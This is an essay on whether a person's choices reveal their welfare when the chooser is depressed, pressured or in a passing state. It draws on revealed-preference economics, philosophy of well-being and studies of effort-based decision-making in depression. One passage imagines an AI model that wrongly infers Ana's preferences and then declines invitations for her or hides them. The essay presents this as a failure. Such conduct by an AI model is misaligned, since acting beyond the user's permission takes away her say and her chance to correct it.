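# Choices as Evidence of Welfare When the Chooser Is Depressed, Under Pressure or in a Passing State

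## What does it mean to treat a choice as evidence about someone's welfare?

A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. Nobody can observe it from outside, so anyone who wants to benefit someone else has to rely on signs, and the most convenient sign is usually what that person chooses. Economists judge policies by what people would choose, doctors ask patients which treatment they want, and engineers build AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. (One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goal from the behaviour that would serve it.) All of them assume that choices carry information about how well lives go. That assumption is fairly safe when the chooser is well informed, calm and free, but much less safe when the chooser is depressed, under pressure or in a state that will soon pass. People in those conditions are often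 the ones who most need others to judge their welfare correctly.

### Choice, preference and welfare

Ana's friends ask her to dinner every Friday, and for two months she has said no. Her choice is the refusal, which other people can observe. Her preference is how she ranks staying home against going out, taking into account everything that matters to her. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. An observer can go from "she declined" to "she would rather not go" to "she is better off at home" without noticing the two inferences, either of which can be wrong.

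Ana may be wrong about her options. If she declines dinner because she wrongly believes that her friends invited her out of pity, her refusal reveals little about how she would rank the dinner they are actually offering. More generally, Grill describes in *Respect for what?* how a person may choose one thing, prefer another, and prefer a third once free of false beliefs. Ana may also rank the options by something other than her own good. Suppose she prefers, all things considered, to stay in because she has promised to sit with her mother on Fridays. The dinner might still have been better for her.

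Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, traces much of the confusion to two senses of the word "preference". In the behavioural sense, people always prefer what they choose, because the preference reflects every motive they have. Someone who hates the thought of going to the dentist but goes anyway preferred, in this sense, to go. A genuine preference reflects only what attracts or repels the person. A woman who drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober behaviourally prefers the water but genuinely prefers the wine. The economists' all-things-considered ranking is of the behavioural kind. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer welfare from behaviour because, on Fanciullo's account, behavioural preference is necessarily connected to choice but only incidentally to welfare, while genuine preference is closely connected to welfare but only loosely to choice.

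### Definition, evidence and authority

People who say an observer should go by Ana's choices may mean that choice defines welfare, that choice is evidence of welfare, or that choice has authority whatever it shows about welfare.

The boldest claim comes from an approach that the economist Douglas Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel, which "defines welfare directly in terms of choice". In its simplest form, this definition means Ana cannot be wrong about her Fridays, because choosing the evening at home is what makes it the better one. Fanciullo objects that someone who can pick only between ten minutes of torture and twenty will pick ten, though ten minutes of torture makes nobody better off. A defender can reply that ten minutes is still better than twenty, and that choices were only ever supposed to rank options. That seems right about torture, but it does not help with another of Fanciullo's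 cases, in which someone knowingly takes on a harm in another person's place, because the chooser then picks the option that is worse for them.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a more moderate position that is easily confused with this definition. He argues that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, provided the person can form those preferences with accurate information and considered judgement. A hasty or misinformed refusal may not reveal such preferences. So even a philosopher who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences may have to treat a particular choice as fallible evidence of it.

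Hausman and McPherson (2009) set out the evidential view in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They concede that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, but hold that preferences reliably indicate welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions Hausman attaches to this view: the chooser has true beliefs about which options are open, judges competently what is good for her, and aims at her own good. Ana's belief about pity would fail the condition on beliefs, and the promise to her mother would fail the condition on aims. Hersch's example of failing the condition on competence is a person who misjudges her own good because she is "emotionally frail" at that moment.

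Critics doubt that choices are good enough evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that nobody has yet shown self-interested preferences to be sufficiently reliable. Fanciullo goes further, arguing that the link between choice and genuine preference is too weak to be evidential at all, because people so often go reluctantly to the dentist or to early meetings. That claim is too strong, because a choice counts as evidence if it is more probable when the option is good for the chooser than when it is bad, and this can be true despite many exceptions. Fanciullo also finds it plausible that choices are evidence when Hausman's conditions hold, which would be hard to explain if the link were never evidential.

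Hersch raises a more troublesome objection. The reasoning that lets us treat choices as evidence also lets us use other measures, such as life satisfaction surveys or life expectancy figures, and when the measures disagree, the evidential view gives no reason to favor the choices. Ana's refusals and her complaints of loneliness, for example, may support opposite conclusions about her welfare. This is a serious gap for a policy-maker who must pick a single measure. A friend of Ana's is better placed because she can weigh both kinds of evidence, though she needs some idea of how reliable each one is.

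The claim of authority is different in kind. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, illustrates it with two hospital patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive, but he refuses it, though he understands that the risk is small and the benefit large. Carl needs the same operation and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, does not grasp the risks and suspects his doctor of conspiring. Bob has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express this particular choice, and Carl does not. For Groll, Bob's will is "structurally decisive", which means the doctor must treat it as a demand and not deliberate about what would be good for Bob. Carl's will can be at most "substantially decisive", which means it counts as part of his good, perhaps the weightiest part. Forcing surgery on him may do more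 harm than the tube does good, and having some say in one's own life may be good even for someone in Carl's condition.

Groll distinguishes authority from evidence by comparing demands with statements. The more reason there is to think a statement false, the less anyone should believe it on the speaker's word, but a demand keeps its force even when everybody knows that complying will do no good.

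Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, seems to contradict this by concluding that where preferences are poor evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. But Hausman is asking why public policy should respond to preferences, and counts rights and justice as separate considerations, whereas Bob's refusal concerns his own body. The two positions are compatible if one keeps track of who is deciding what. Bernheim defends deferring to people's own judgement both because my life is mine and because only I know how I feel. Depression can weaken the second reason, by distorting a person's expectations of how she will feel, without affecting the first. Ana's friends may therefore keep asking her to come to the restaurant, but they may not take her there against her will, however sure they are that she would enjoy it.

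### What each theory of welfare makes of a refusal

We can treat a choice as evidence about someone's welfare without settling what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry groups theories of welfare into three main families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, or would want with better information. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in a way that can't be reduced to pleasure or satisfied desire.

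A hedonist would treat Ana's refusal as a forecast from the person who best remembers how these dinners feel. A desire theorist would treat it as an expression, though possibly a poor one, of what she wants. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised to be a monk who turns down work as a cook or gardener outside the monastery because he has no conception of either life. He might have been better off outside. An objective-list theorist would say that friendship is good for Ana whether or not she feels like it. Her choice can still be relevant, because she knows better than any onlooker whether these people are friends or merely company. Some philosophers also put autonomy on the list.

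Each theory treats the refusal as evidence, but they disagree about what it is evidence of. A theory of welfare also does not by itself justify interfering with anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can consistently hold both that a person is quite wrong about her own good and that nobody may interfere with her for her own sake.

### How far one refusal should move an observer

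The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. For Ana the relevant likelihood ratio is the probability that she declines if the outing would be bad for her, divided by the probability that she declines if it would be good. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 4. An observer who began with no idea either way, at 0.5, should now put the probability that the outing would be bad for her at

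0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

Now suppose that Ana is depressed, and that depression makes her decline good outings with probability 0.7. She is then almost as likely to decline a good outing as a bad one, so the ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The same refusal raises the observer's probability that the outing would be bad for her from 0.5 to only 0.53.

Usually the observer does not know whether Ana is depressed. If there is a 30 percent chance that she is, the probability that she declines a good outing is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35. The ratio is then about 2.3 and the answer about 0.70.

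The calculation assumes that depression leaves the 0.8 unchanged. It also makes the more doubtful assumption that depression is independent of whether the outing is good for her. Depression often brings anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in things once enjoyed, so the dinner may really be worse for Ana than it was last year. It is also possible that company is just what she needs. If the probability that the outing is bad for a depressed Ana is 0.7, her refusal should raise the observer's estimate to 0.73. If it is 0.3, the estimate should rise to 0.33. Her refusal adds about three points either way, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what the observer already believed about depression and dinners. Theories of welfare also start to disagree here, because a hedonist will think a dinner Ana cannot enjoy does little for her, while an objective-list theorist may still count the friendship.

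Repeated refusals add less evidence than one would think. Suppose the Friday dinners are either all good for her or all bad, and each refusal has a ratio of 4. If the refusals were independent, five in a row would raise the observer's probability that the dinners are bad for her above 0.999. But a depression that lasts five weeks would affect all five refusals. If the observer allows a 30 percent chance of such a depression and keeps the original figures, the probability should rise only to about 0.87.

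To estimate how often Ana declines good evenings, an observer needs a way to recognise a good evening other than by whether she went. Hausman accepts this. As Hersch reports, Hausman's observer uses platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it, to judge when to trust choices. In Ana's case, the observer might check how she felt on the Fridays when she did go.

### Depression, pressure and passing states

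Depression weakens the inference from Ana's choices to her welfare by making her refuse evenings that would do her good. Pressure, in the form of threats, other people's expectations or a lack of acceptable options, can mislead us even when she chooses well. If Ana's partner sulks for days whenever she goes out, she might stay in to keep the peace, and given the sulking she may even be right that staying in is better for her. Her refusal is then decent evidence about an evening out followed by days of sulking, but poor evidence about the dinner itself or about what she would do if her partner behaved better.

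A passing state is a temporary condition, such as a crisis, a craving or acute pain, in which a person chooses differently than before or after. If Ana declines because she has a migraine, her refusal may be excellent evidence of what is good for her tonight, but it would be a mistake to apply it to next Friday. Depression, pressure and passing states can also overlap. Many depressive episodes pass, and a depressed person may give in more easily to a sulking partner.

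An AI that learns from behaviour will face all of these problems, because it learns from people in whatever condition they are in. An assistant might, for example, read Ana's messages and draft her replies. Low mood, a difficult partner or a run of migraines could each produce the same record of five polite refusals in five weeks. If the assistant's designers had built in the figure of 0.2 for everyone, it would now put the probability that these dinners are bad for her close to 1. It might start declining for her or stop showing her the invitations, and she could then no longer prove it wrong by accepting one.

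## Why do economists infer welfare from choices, and where does the inference fail?

An assistant that concludes from five refusals that Ana is better off at home is applying a rather crude version of a rule that economists have used since the 1930s. Under the revealed-preference approach, they infer a person's preferences from her choices, and they usually also assume she is better off when she gets what she prefers. Some economists accept the rule without qualification. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who call one policy better than another for a person if and only if she would choose it, given the opportunity.

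### The case for trusting choices

The approach begins with a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks x when she could have had y, she must not pick y on another occasion when she could have had x. Suppose Ana can stay at home or go to dinner, and she stays at home. If her friends then add a trip to the cinema as a third option, she may switch to the cinema or still stay at home, but she violates the axiom if she picks dinner. She also violates it if she picks dinner when she faces the original two options again.

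Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that if people obey the axiom, an economist can find out whether they prefer x to y by offering them the pair. If they can also compare any two options, and never prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, the economist can usually describe all their choices as maximising a single utility function, and use that function to measure their welfare. The economist doesn't have to ask what they were thinking or decide what a good life contains.

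People can choose consistently without choosing what is good for them, so economists need another reason to trust choices. Besides respect for the chooser and her better knowledge of how she feels, Bernheim mentions that a general policy of deferring to choices may make people better off by promoting better governance. A planner allowed to overrule choices he considers mistaken will sometimes be wrong about them, and will sometimes judge them mistaken because it suits him. A rule of deference may therefore do more good than case-by-case judgement, even if the planner happens to be right about Ana.

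Thoma (2020) connects deference with humility about what is in other people's interests. Ana knows how tired she is, how the last dinner went and which friends she finds demanding, but an official or an AI system may know none of this. Hausman (2022) explains in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that economists who equated well-being with satisfied preferences could leave each person to determine what makes her own life better or worse.

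Other measures of welfare also have problems. Hersch cites an experiment in which people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. Someone deciding whether to change jobs at least has a reason to consider more than a small piece of recent luck.

This is a good argument for trusting choices in general. But the axiom does not help an observer recognise someone who chooses badly, because a woman who is too depressed to accept any invitation all year still satisfies it.

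### Sympathy, commitment and guilt

The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen criticized the inference from a person's choices to her welfare in a 1977 essay, *Rational Fools*. Sen distinguished sympathy, where concern for others directly affects a person's own welfare, from commitment, where she knowingly chooses something worse for herself than another available option. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the other choose and is indignant when he takes the large apple. When asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one. The other boy cannot see why he is complaining, since the first boy has the apple he would have chosen.

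If the boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he likes to see his friend enjoy the large one, he has lost nothing. His indignation suggests that he would have chosen the small apple out of commitment to good manners, and that the large one would have been better for him. Similarly, Ana may enjoy her Fridays with her mother because her mother enjoys them, or she may be giving up a better evening to keep a promise.

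Bernheim gives a reason to doubt that observing more choices would tell these apart. In his example, a man divides a cash prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it all. He might be happiest if somebody else gave him the whole prize. An economist could try to detect this by letting him choose between dividing the prize himself and having someone else give him all of it. But he would be responsible for that choice too, so guilt may again lead him to avoid taking the whole prize.

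Bernheim also puts the point as a formula. Let f(x) be how good an option is for the chooser leaving guilt aside, g(x) how virtuous it is, and α how heavily guilt weighs on her. Her welfare if she chooses x is

f(x) − α × [the highest g among the available options − g(x)].

Suppose that for Ana an evening with her mother has f = 2 and g = 1, dinner has f = 5 and g = 0, and α is 10. If both are possible, staying gives her 2 and dinner gives her 5 − 10 = −5, so she stays. If her mother is away and dinner is the only option, she has nothing to feel guilty about and gets 5. If the 2 were an 8, Ana would make exactly the same choices, although she would be better off with her mother than on a guiltless evening out. When α is this large, a person always picks the most virtuous option. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom and show how she ranks options by virtue, but how well off she ends up depends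 on f, which doesn't affect her choices and so can't be learned from them.

Few people are so completely ruled by guilt, but excessive guilt is a common symptom of depression, and a controlling partner may encourage it. The extreme case therefore describes depressed or pressured choosers better than it describes the average shopper.

### Beliefs, motives and judgement

Even when people care only about themselves, their choices do not reveal their preferences directly. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists in practice treat preferences as states of mind that determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a simple example for another purpose. Competing household energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and consumers often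 fail to buy from the cheapest. This does not show that they prefer to pay more, because they want a low bill and are wrong about which tariff will give them one.

Ana's refusal is harder to interpret. She might decline because she longs to see her friends but expects them to ignore her, or because she expects a warm welcome but does not want it. An observer who knows neither her beliefs nor her wants could explain the refusal either way.

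Even if the observer works out Ana's preference, Hausman's conditions on beliefs, competence and aims still apply. A depressed Ana may know exactly where the dinner is and who is coming, but greatly underestimate how much the evening would benefit her. She may also believe that her friends have a better time without her, and stay away for their sake. Her motive is then unselfish only because of a false belief, and an observer who respected the choice as generous would miss the error. But depression does not spoil every decision. If Ana finds it hard to follow a conversation in a noisy room, she may be right that a walk with one friend would be better. The conditions have to hold for the particular decision, and an observer cannot tell from a diagnosis alone whether they do.

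The pressured chooser is more awkward for Hausman, because she can meet all the conditions. When Ana stays in to avoid her partner's sulking, she may know exactly what awaits her, judge correctly that dinner is not worth it, and have her own comfort in mind. Hausman's conditions concern the chooser, and here the trouble lies in her options. An observer therefore has to count the sulking as part of the evening out. (This may not be enough if years of sulking have taught her not to want evenings out at all, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.)

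Hausman, quoted by Infante and colleagues, says economists should distrust preferences affected by flaws such as overconfidence, exaggerated optimism, inertia, conformity and addiction. Inertia and conformity cover some of the effects of depression and pressure. But Hausman seems to have had ordinary consumers in mind, since his examples include exaggerated optimism but not exaggerated pessimism.

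### Can anyone show that choices are reliable?

Hausman and McPherson's evidential view allows for exceptions, so none of these failures refutes it. But the view needs choices to be reliable evidence of welfare in some recognisable class of cases, and Sarch finds no proof that they are.

Hausman's platitudes about well-being are meant to help, but where a platitude already settles what is good for someone, an observer hardly needs that person's choices. Hersch therefore suggests a more charitable reading of Hausman, in which the observer uses platitudes to check that people choose well in obvious cases. The observer then trusts their choices in similar cases that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. Hersch grants that this extrapolation needs its own justification.

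The inference then depends on which cases count as similar. An observer who finds that healthy people choose their evenings well and assumes the same of depressed people ignores the one difference that matters. A defender of the evidential view may reply that the observer can use Ana's refusal without generalizing from healthy people or proving that self-interested preferences are reliable in general. She needs a likelihood ratio for refusals like this one from people like Ana, which she can estimate by finding out how these evenings turn out when such people do go. This seems a fair answer to Sarch, though it replaces one general proof with a great deal of detailed work.

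It also requires a way to judge how the evenings turned out, which raises Hersch's worry about conflicting measures again. Hersch describes an experiment by Schreiber and Kahneman in which most people chose a longer burst of unpleasant noise over a shorter one. Their choices fitted a rule of judging an episode by its worst moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted. Someone who adds up the discomfort moment by moment will say that they chose badly, while someone who cares about the memory they took away may say that they chose well. An observer therefore has to decide which experience counts before using experience to measure how reliable choices are.

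Agreement between several measures of welfare is reassuring when they go wrong for different reasons. Finding a dime may inflate a person's answer to a survey, but it probably won't affect her plans for next month. Depression is a bigger problem because it can distort both at once, lowering her opinion of her life and her willingness to leave the house.

### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the problem of reliability by defining welfare in terms of choice, but they still have to deal with people who choose differently on different occasions. As Infante and colleagues explain, a choice situation in their framework consists of the options and some "ancillary conditions", such as the way a menu presents the dishes. These conditions may affect the choice, but the planner treats them as irrelevant to welfare. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, dinner is better for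 Ana than staying at home if she never picks home when dinner is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

Suppose her friends sometimes ask her on Monday about the coming Friday, and sometimes ring at six o'clock on the day.

| When they ask | Options | Ana picks |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | home or dinner | dinner |
| Friday at six | home or dinner | home |
| Monday | dinner or office party | dinner |
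| Friday at six | dinner or office party | dinner |

If the time of asking is an ancillary condition, dinner is better for Ana than the office party, because she never picks the party when she could have dinner. Dinner and home can't be ranked, because she picks each on some occasion when the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel tell the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains", and Bernheim has rightly defended this as intellectual honesty. But Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, object that the people whose choices vary most with circumstances may be the ones for whom policy-makers most need an answer.

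To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel exclude "suspect" situations, in which something impairs the person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out her intentions. But two observers can apply this criterion to the same record of choices and reach opposite conclusions. One might decide that Ana is too exhausted by Friday evening to think clearly, exclude her Friday choices and conclude that dinner is better than home. The other might decide that on Mondays she fails to take in how tired she will be by the end of the week, exclude her Monday choices and conclude that home is better than dinner.

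A field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe, raises the same difficulty. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later and were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Hunger today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but that does not show that an apple was the right choice. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* discusses deciding by counting only the choices that people make after rational deliberation. That may be a sensible way to screen out impulses, but it would not screen out choices shaped by depression, because a depressed person may think about an invitation for days and still refuse it for bad reasons.

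According to Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, Bernheim has since proposed that a choice is a mistake if it conflicts with the information the person had, and if she would have chosen differently had she understood her situation correctly. A visitor to Britain who steps into the road after looking the wrong way has plainly made a mistake. With depression, a psychiatrist, an economist and the patient may disagree about which choices are suspect, and the result depends heavily on who decides. Suppose an observer has seen Ana only while she was depressed, and has never seen her choose dinner. If the observer treats none of her choices as suspect, she appears perfectly consistent, and the criterion unambiguously ranks home above dinner. If the observer excludes everything she chose while depressed, there may be no recent choices left, and Ana loses her say over how she lives now.

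Threats do not fit the definition of a suspect situation well. Ana can still attend to information and think it through when her partner sulks, so an observer will treat her choice to stay in as sound unless the observer also asks what she intended to do before her partner objected.

### The inner rational agent

Besides excluding bad choices, Hausman and many behavioural economists want to reconstruct what a person would have preferred if she had made no mistakes. Hausman calls this "preference purification". Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, whose work Infante and colleagues review, apply the idea to a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, and some of the answers contradict each other. The physician fits a model to the answers that allows for biases in how the patient judges probabilities and weighs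 losses against gains. The physician then sets both biases to zero and chooses the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

Infante and colleagues argue that this picture assumes an "inner rational agent", with complete and consistent preferences, inside a shell of faulty psychology. They doubt that such an agent exists. In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $3.12 when they chose between the mug and money, and at $7.12 when the experimenters gave them the mug and then offered to buy it back. The difference seems irrational, but we can't infer from it which price, if either, a student's inner agent would endorse.

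Their main argument concerns Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but there may be no fact about how he should trade one off against the other. If there is none, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards whatever is in front, and his choices will vary just as Joe's do. Hausman cannot easily object, because he accepts that sound reasoning may fail to rank some pairs of options. A contributor to a London School of Economics blog concludes from similar considerations that we should not assume inconsistent choices involve a mistake, such as a false belief, without specific grounds for suspecting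 one.

Depression can cause errors of reasoning, which purification is meant to correct, but it can also change what a person feels. Suppose we give a depressed Ana perfect reasoning and leave her feelings as they are. She stops believing that her friends pity her, and she forecasts the evening accurately. If she has lost the capacity for enjoyment, she may correctly predict that she will sit through the meal feeling nothing, and she may reasonably stay at home. To conclude that the "real" Ana wants to go, someone has to remove the numbness as well, which requires a view about which feelings are truly hers and not just a correction to her reasoning.

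Ana's forecasts, however, can be checked against what happens. If she expects a miserable evening, goes anyway and has a good time, she was wrong, and we can say so without imagining an inner Ana who is never depressed. Similarly, Infante and colleagues accept that consumers who pick the more expensive energy tariff are making a mistake, because an observer can judge the choice by price, which does not depend on how the consumer sees the options.

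### Whose assumptions?

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think that economists should admit which values they rely on when they turn inconsistent choices into a measure of welfare. One is consumer sovereignty, the view that whatever a person chooses in a given context is better for her in that context. Another is that her welfare ranking stays the same in every context. Economists could hold both as long as they assumed that context didn't affect people's choices. They can't hold both in Ana's case. If each of her choices is right for its own context, then dinner is better for her on Monday and home is better on Friday, so a planner has no stable ranking to use.

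Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use "context" to mean anything that influences a choice without being relevant to the person's welfare, such as the weather or the mood of the moment. Ana's low mood fits this definition if it only makes the dinner look worse, but not if it makes the dinner worse by taking away her enjoyment, because then it is relevant to her welfare. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the theorist decides which factors are relevant and may get it wrong.

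Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker principle, consumer autonomy. An observer should rely on a choice only if the person making it knows which irrelevant factors are influencing it and accepts their influence. Acceptance matters because a smoker may know about a craving and still be unable to resist it. They would make people aware of these influences and let them compare the views they take in different contexts, rather than calculate what people would choose without their biases. A friend could remind Ana on Friday that she said yes on Monday, and ask which answer she stands by. This is attractive because it leaves the decision with her. But suppose she replies that her low mood makes every invitation look dreadful and that she still cannot face going. Her friend then has a reason to distrust the refusal, though the principle doesn't establish that dinner would be better for her.

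Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, doubts that economists can infer welfare from behaviour without assuming something about what people ought to care about. Kolmar identifies several questions that behaviour leaves open. One is how to divide up the options, for instance whether dinner when Ana is well and dinner when she is depressed are the same option. Another is how satisfying a preference translates into experience. People also have no experience of options that are new to them. Economists must settle these questions to get a ranking, but in Kolmar's view doing so introduces an unstated claim about what is good for people, whatever they themselves think.

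The conclusion may be too strong. An economist could use Ana's own attitudes to decide which influences count as errors, much as Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest, and the assumption would then depend on what she thinks. This works if she is consistently embarrassed by her Friday refusals. But she may disown the refusal every Monday and the acceptance every Friday, and an economist who then favours her Monday view needs a reason beyond Ana's own attitudes.

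## How does depression change the way people choose?

An economist who wants to favour Ana's Monday acceptance over her Friday refusal could look for evidence that depression distorts how she decides. Before she says yes to an invitation, Ana has to expect some reward from it, judge the reward worth the effort, wait and risk, and believe she can get through the evening. If she goes, she can learn from how it turned out. Psychologists have studied each of these, mostly with laboratory games for points or small sums of money, and depression doesn't seem to affect them all equally.

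### Apples and grip strength

In *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025) offered people apples on a screen, which counted as points, in return for squeezing a handle. They first measured how hard each person could squeeze. On every trial the person saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and a bar showing the force needed to win them, which was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of that person's maximum. She could refuse and move on to the next tree. If she accepted, she usually had to hold the squeeze for three seconds to win the apples. Each of the 16 combinations came up five times, making 80 offers. Because the researchers scaled the force to each person's strength, they were unlikely to mistake a weak grip for low motivation.

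The study compared 41 people who were currently depressed, 46 who had recovered from depression, 36 healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child, and 57 healthy people with no such family history. None of them was taking medication, which matters because antidepressants can themselves blunt the brain's response to rewards.

Valton and colleagues fitted 70 models to the choices. In the best one, the chance that a person accepts an offer rises with a score of the form

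K + r × apples − e₁ × effort − e₂ × effort².

Here r is her sensitivity to reward, and e₁ and e₂ describe how much she minds effort and how steeply her dislike of it rises as the effort grows. K is her acceptance bias, a general tendency to accept or refuse offers, whatever their reward and effort. The three possible causes of frequent refusals produce different patterns of choices. If apples mean little to her, the number on the tree will hardly affect her answer. If she minds effort unusually much, she will refuse mostly the offers that require hard squeezes. If K is low, she will be less likely to accept offers of every kind.

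The depressed and recovered participants together accepted fewer offers than the two healthy groups together, and their acceptance bias was lower by d = 0.39 (the difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations). The researchers had expected depressed people to care less about reward and mind effort more, but sensitivity to reward and to effort did not differ detectably. The test for effort was only partial because the researchers had fixed e₁ at the same value for everyone in this comparison, so a difference could only have appeared in e₂.

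The comparisons between individual groups are less consistent. Recovered people had a lower acceptance bias than the relatives (d = 0.61) and than the healthy people without a family history (d = 0.41). Currently depressed people also had a lower bias than the relatives (d = 0.41), but in the most obvious comparison, with the healthy people without a family history, their bias was not significantly lower. Valton and colleagues suggest that a low acceptance bias may be a lasting trait that makes people prone to depression, or a lasting effect of having been depressed. The relatives did not share it, which counts against the first explanation unless they were unusually resilient. They may have been, since many had already passed the age at which depression most often begins.

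Even the combined difference is small. If acceptance bias follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.39 means the two curves overlap by about 85 percent. A randomly chosen person from the depressed and recovered groups would have a lower bias than a randomly chosen healthy person about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. So an observer who learns only that Ana is depressed can't conclude much about her acceptance bias.

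If she does have a low one, some of her choices are still good evidence. In the apple game, depressed people still preferred more apples to fewer and easy squeezes to hard ones. Similarly, Ana may turn down too many invitations and still be a good judge of which outing is better, so an observer can trust her steady preference for dinner over the office party more than her choice to stay at home.

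A low acceptance bias also makes an acceptance stronger evidence that the option is good. Suppose, for illustration, that when Ana is well, she accepts good outings with probability 0.88 and bad ones with probability 0.27. She is then about 6 times as likely to refuse a bad outing as a good one (0.73/0.12), and about 3 times as likely to accept a good outing as a bad one (0.88/0.27). If a lower acceptance bias reduces her probabilities of accepting to 0.73 and 0.12, the ratios swap, to about 3 for a refusal and 6 for an acceptance.

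The bias may be connected to Ana's welfare, although the reasoning so far treats them as separate. Valton and colleagues think it could reflect people's low confidence in their ability to make the effort. They also can't rule out fatigue, although they found no group differences in fatigue during the task. If every outing exhausts Ana, whatever it involves, she may be right to refuse more of them.

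### Reward and effort in other experiments

Earlier work suggested that depressed people do respond less to rewards. In *Effort-based decision-making in major depressive disorder* (Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues, 2012), people chose between an easy task, pressing a button slowly, and a hard one, pressing it fast for a larger reward. The chance of winning varied. Depressed people chose the hard task less often, and the size and probability of the reward guided their choices less. Those whose depressive episodes had lasted longer scored lower on the task.

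Valton and colleagues point out that this game never offers a large reward for little effort or a small reward for a lot of effort. Someone who avoids the hard task may therefore be indifferent to the reward or averse to the effort. Most studies of this kind also included people on medication and didn't adjust the hard task to each person's ability.

These are good reasons to prefer the apple game, but its result isn't conclusive. *Examining effects of effort and reward magnitude on effort-cost decision-making* found that both reward and effort contributed to depressed people's reluctance, which was greater in those who were tired or in a current episode. *Computational Phenotyping of Effort-Based Decision Making in Unmedicated Adults With Remitted Depression*, by Kuhn, Palermo and colleagues, studied 40 recovered people, who generally preferred options that took less effort, according to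 the research news service AlphaGalileo. Valton and colleagues note that these people were also more sensitive to high rewards than healthy people, the opposite of what Treadway found in current depression. The review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes work by Berwian and colleagues in which patients who had recovered on antidepressants were more sensitive to effort.

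Some studies found that depressed people were no more reluctant than others to make an effort. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* cites seven studies that found depressed people less willing to make a physical effort and others that found no difference. For mental effort, it cites three that found less willingness and two that did not. In *Physical- and Cognitive-Effort-Based Decision-Making in Depression*, which tested 44 depressed people, those with more severe anhedonia were less motivated to make physical efforts but not mental ones. Park, Lee and Jhung (2025), in *Cognitive effort devaluation and the salience network*, found a link between low motivation and a distaste for mental effort, but only 12 of their 43 participants had more than minimal depression.

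*Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) pooled 48 studies with 3,154 participants. It found a small to medium impairment in reward processing among depressed participants, 0.35 standard deviations overall, though the size varied with what the tasks measured.

| What the tasks measured | Impairment in depression (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
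|---|---|---|
| Weighing known rewards, odds and costs | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.47 |
| Leaning towards the answer that pays more often | 0.64 | 0.27 to 1.02 |
| Speeding up for a reward | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.31 |
| Learning from outcomes | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.59 |

The largest difference comes from tasks in which people make difficult perceptual judgements, and one correct answer pays more often than the other. Depressed people develop a weaker bias than healthy people towards the answer that pays more often. Halahakoon and colleagues mention an analysis suggesting that this happens because depressed people value the reward less. That is hard to reconcile with the unchanged reward sensitivity in the apple game. The results may differ because the apples are in plain view, whereas people doing the perceptual tasks have to learn which answer pays more often.

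The pooled figures may also be too high. The typical study had only a 22 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and there were signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. Halahakoon and colleagues calculate that a study needs 133 people per group to reliably detect a difference of the average size, but the average study had 33. The groups in the apple game also had far fewer than 133 people, so that study could have missed a modest difference in reward sensitivity. None of the pooled studies controlled for income, although depressed people are poorer on average and a small prize may be worth more to them.

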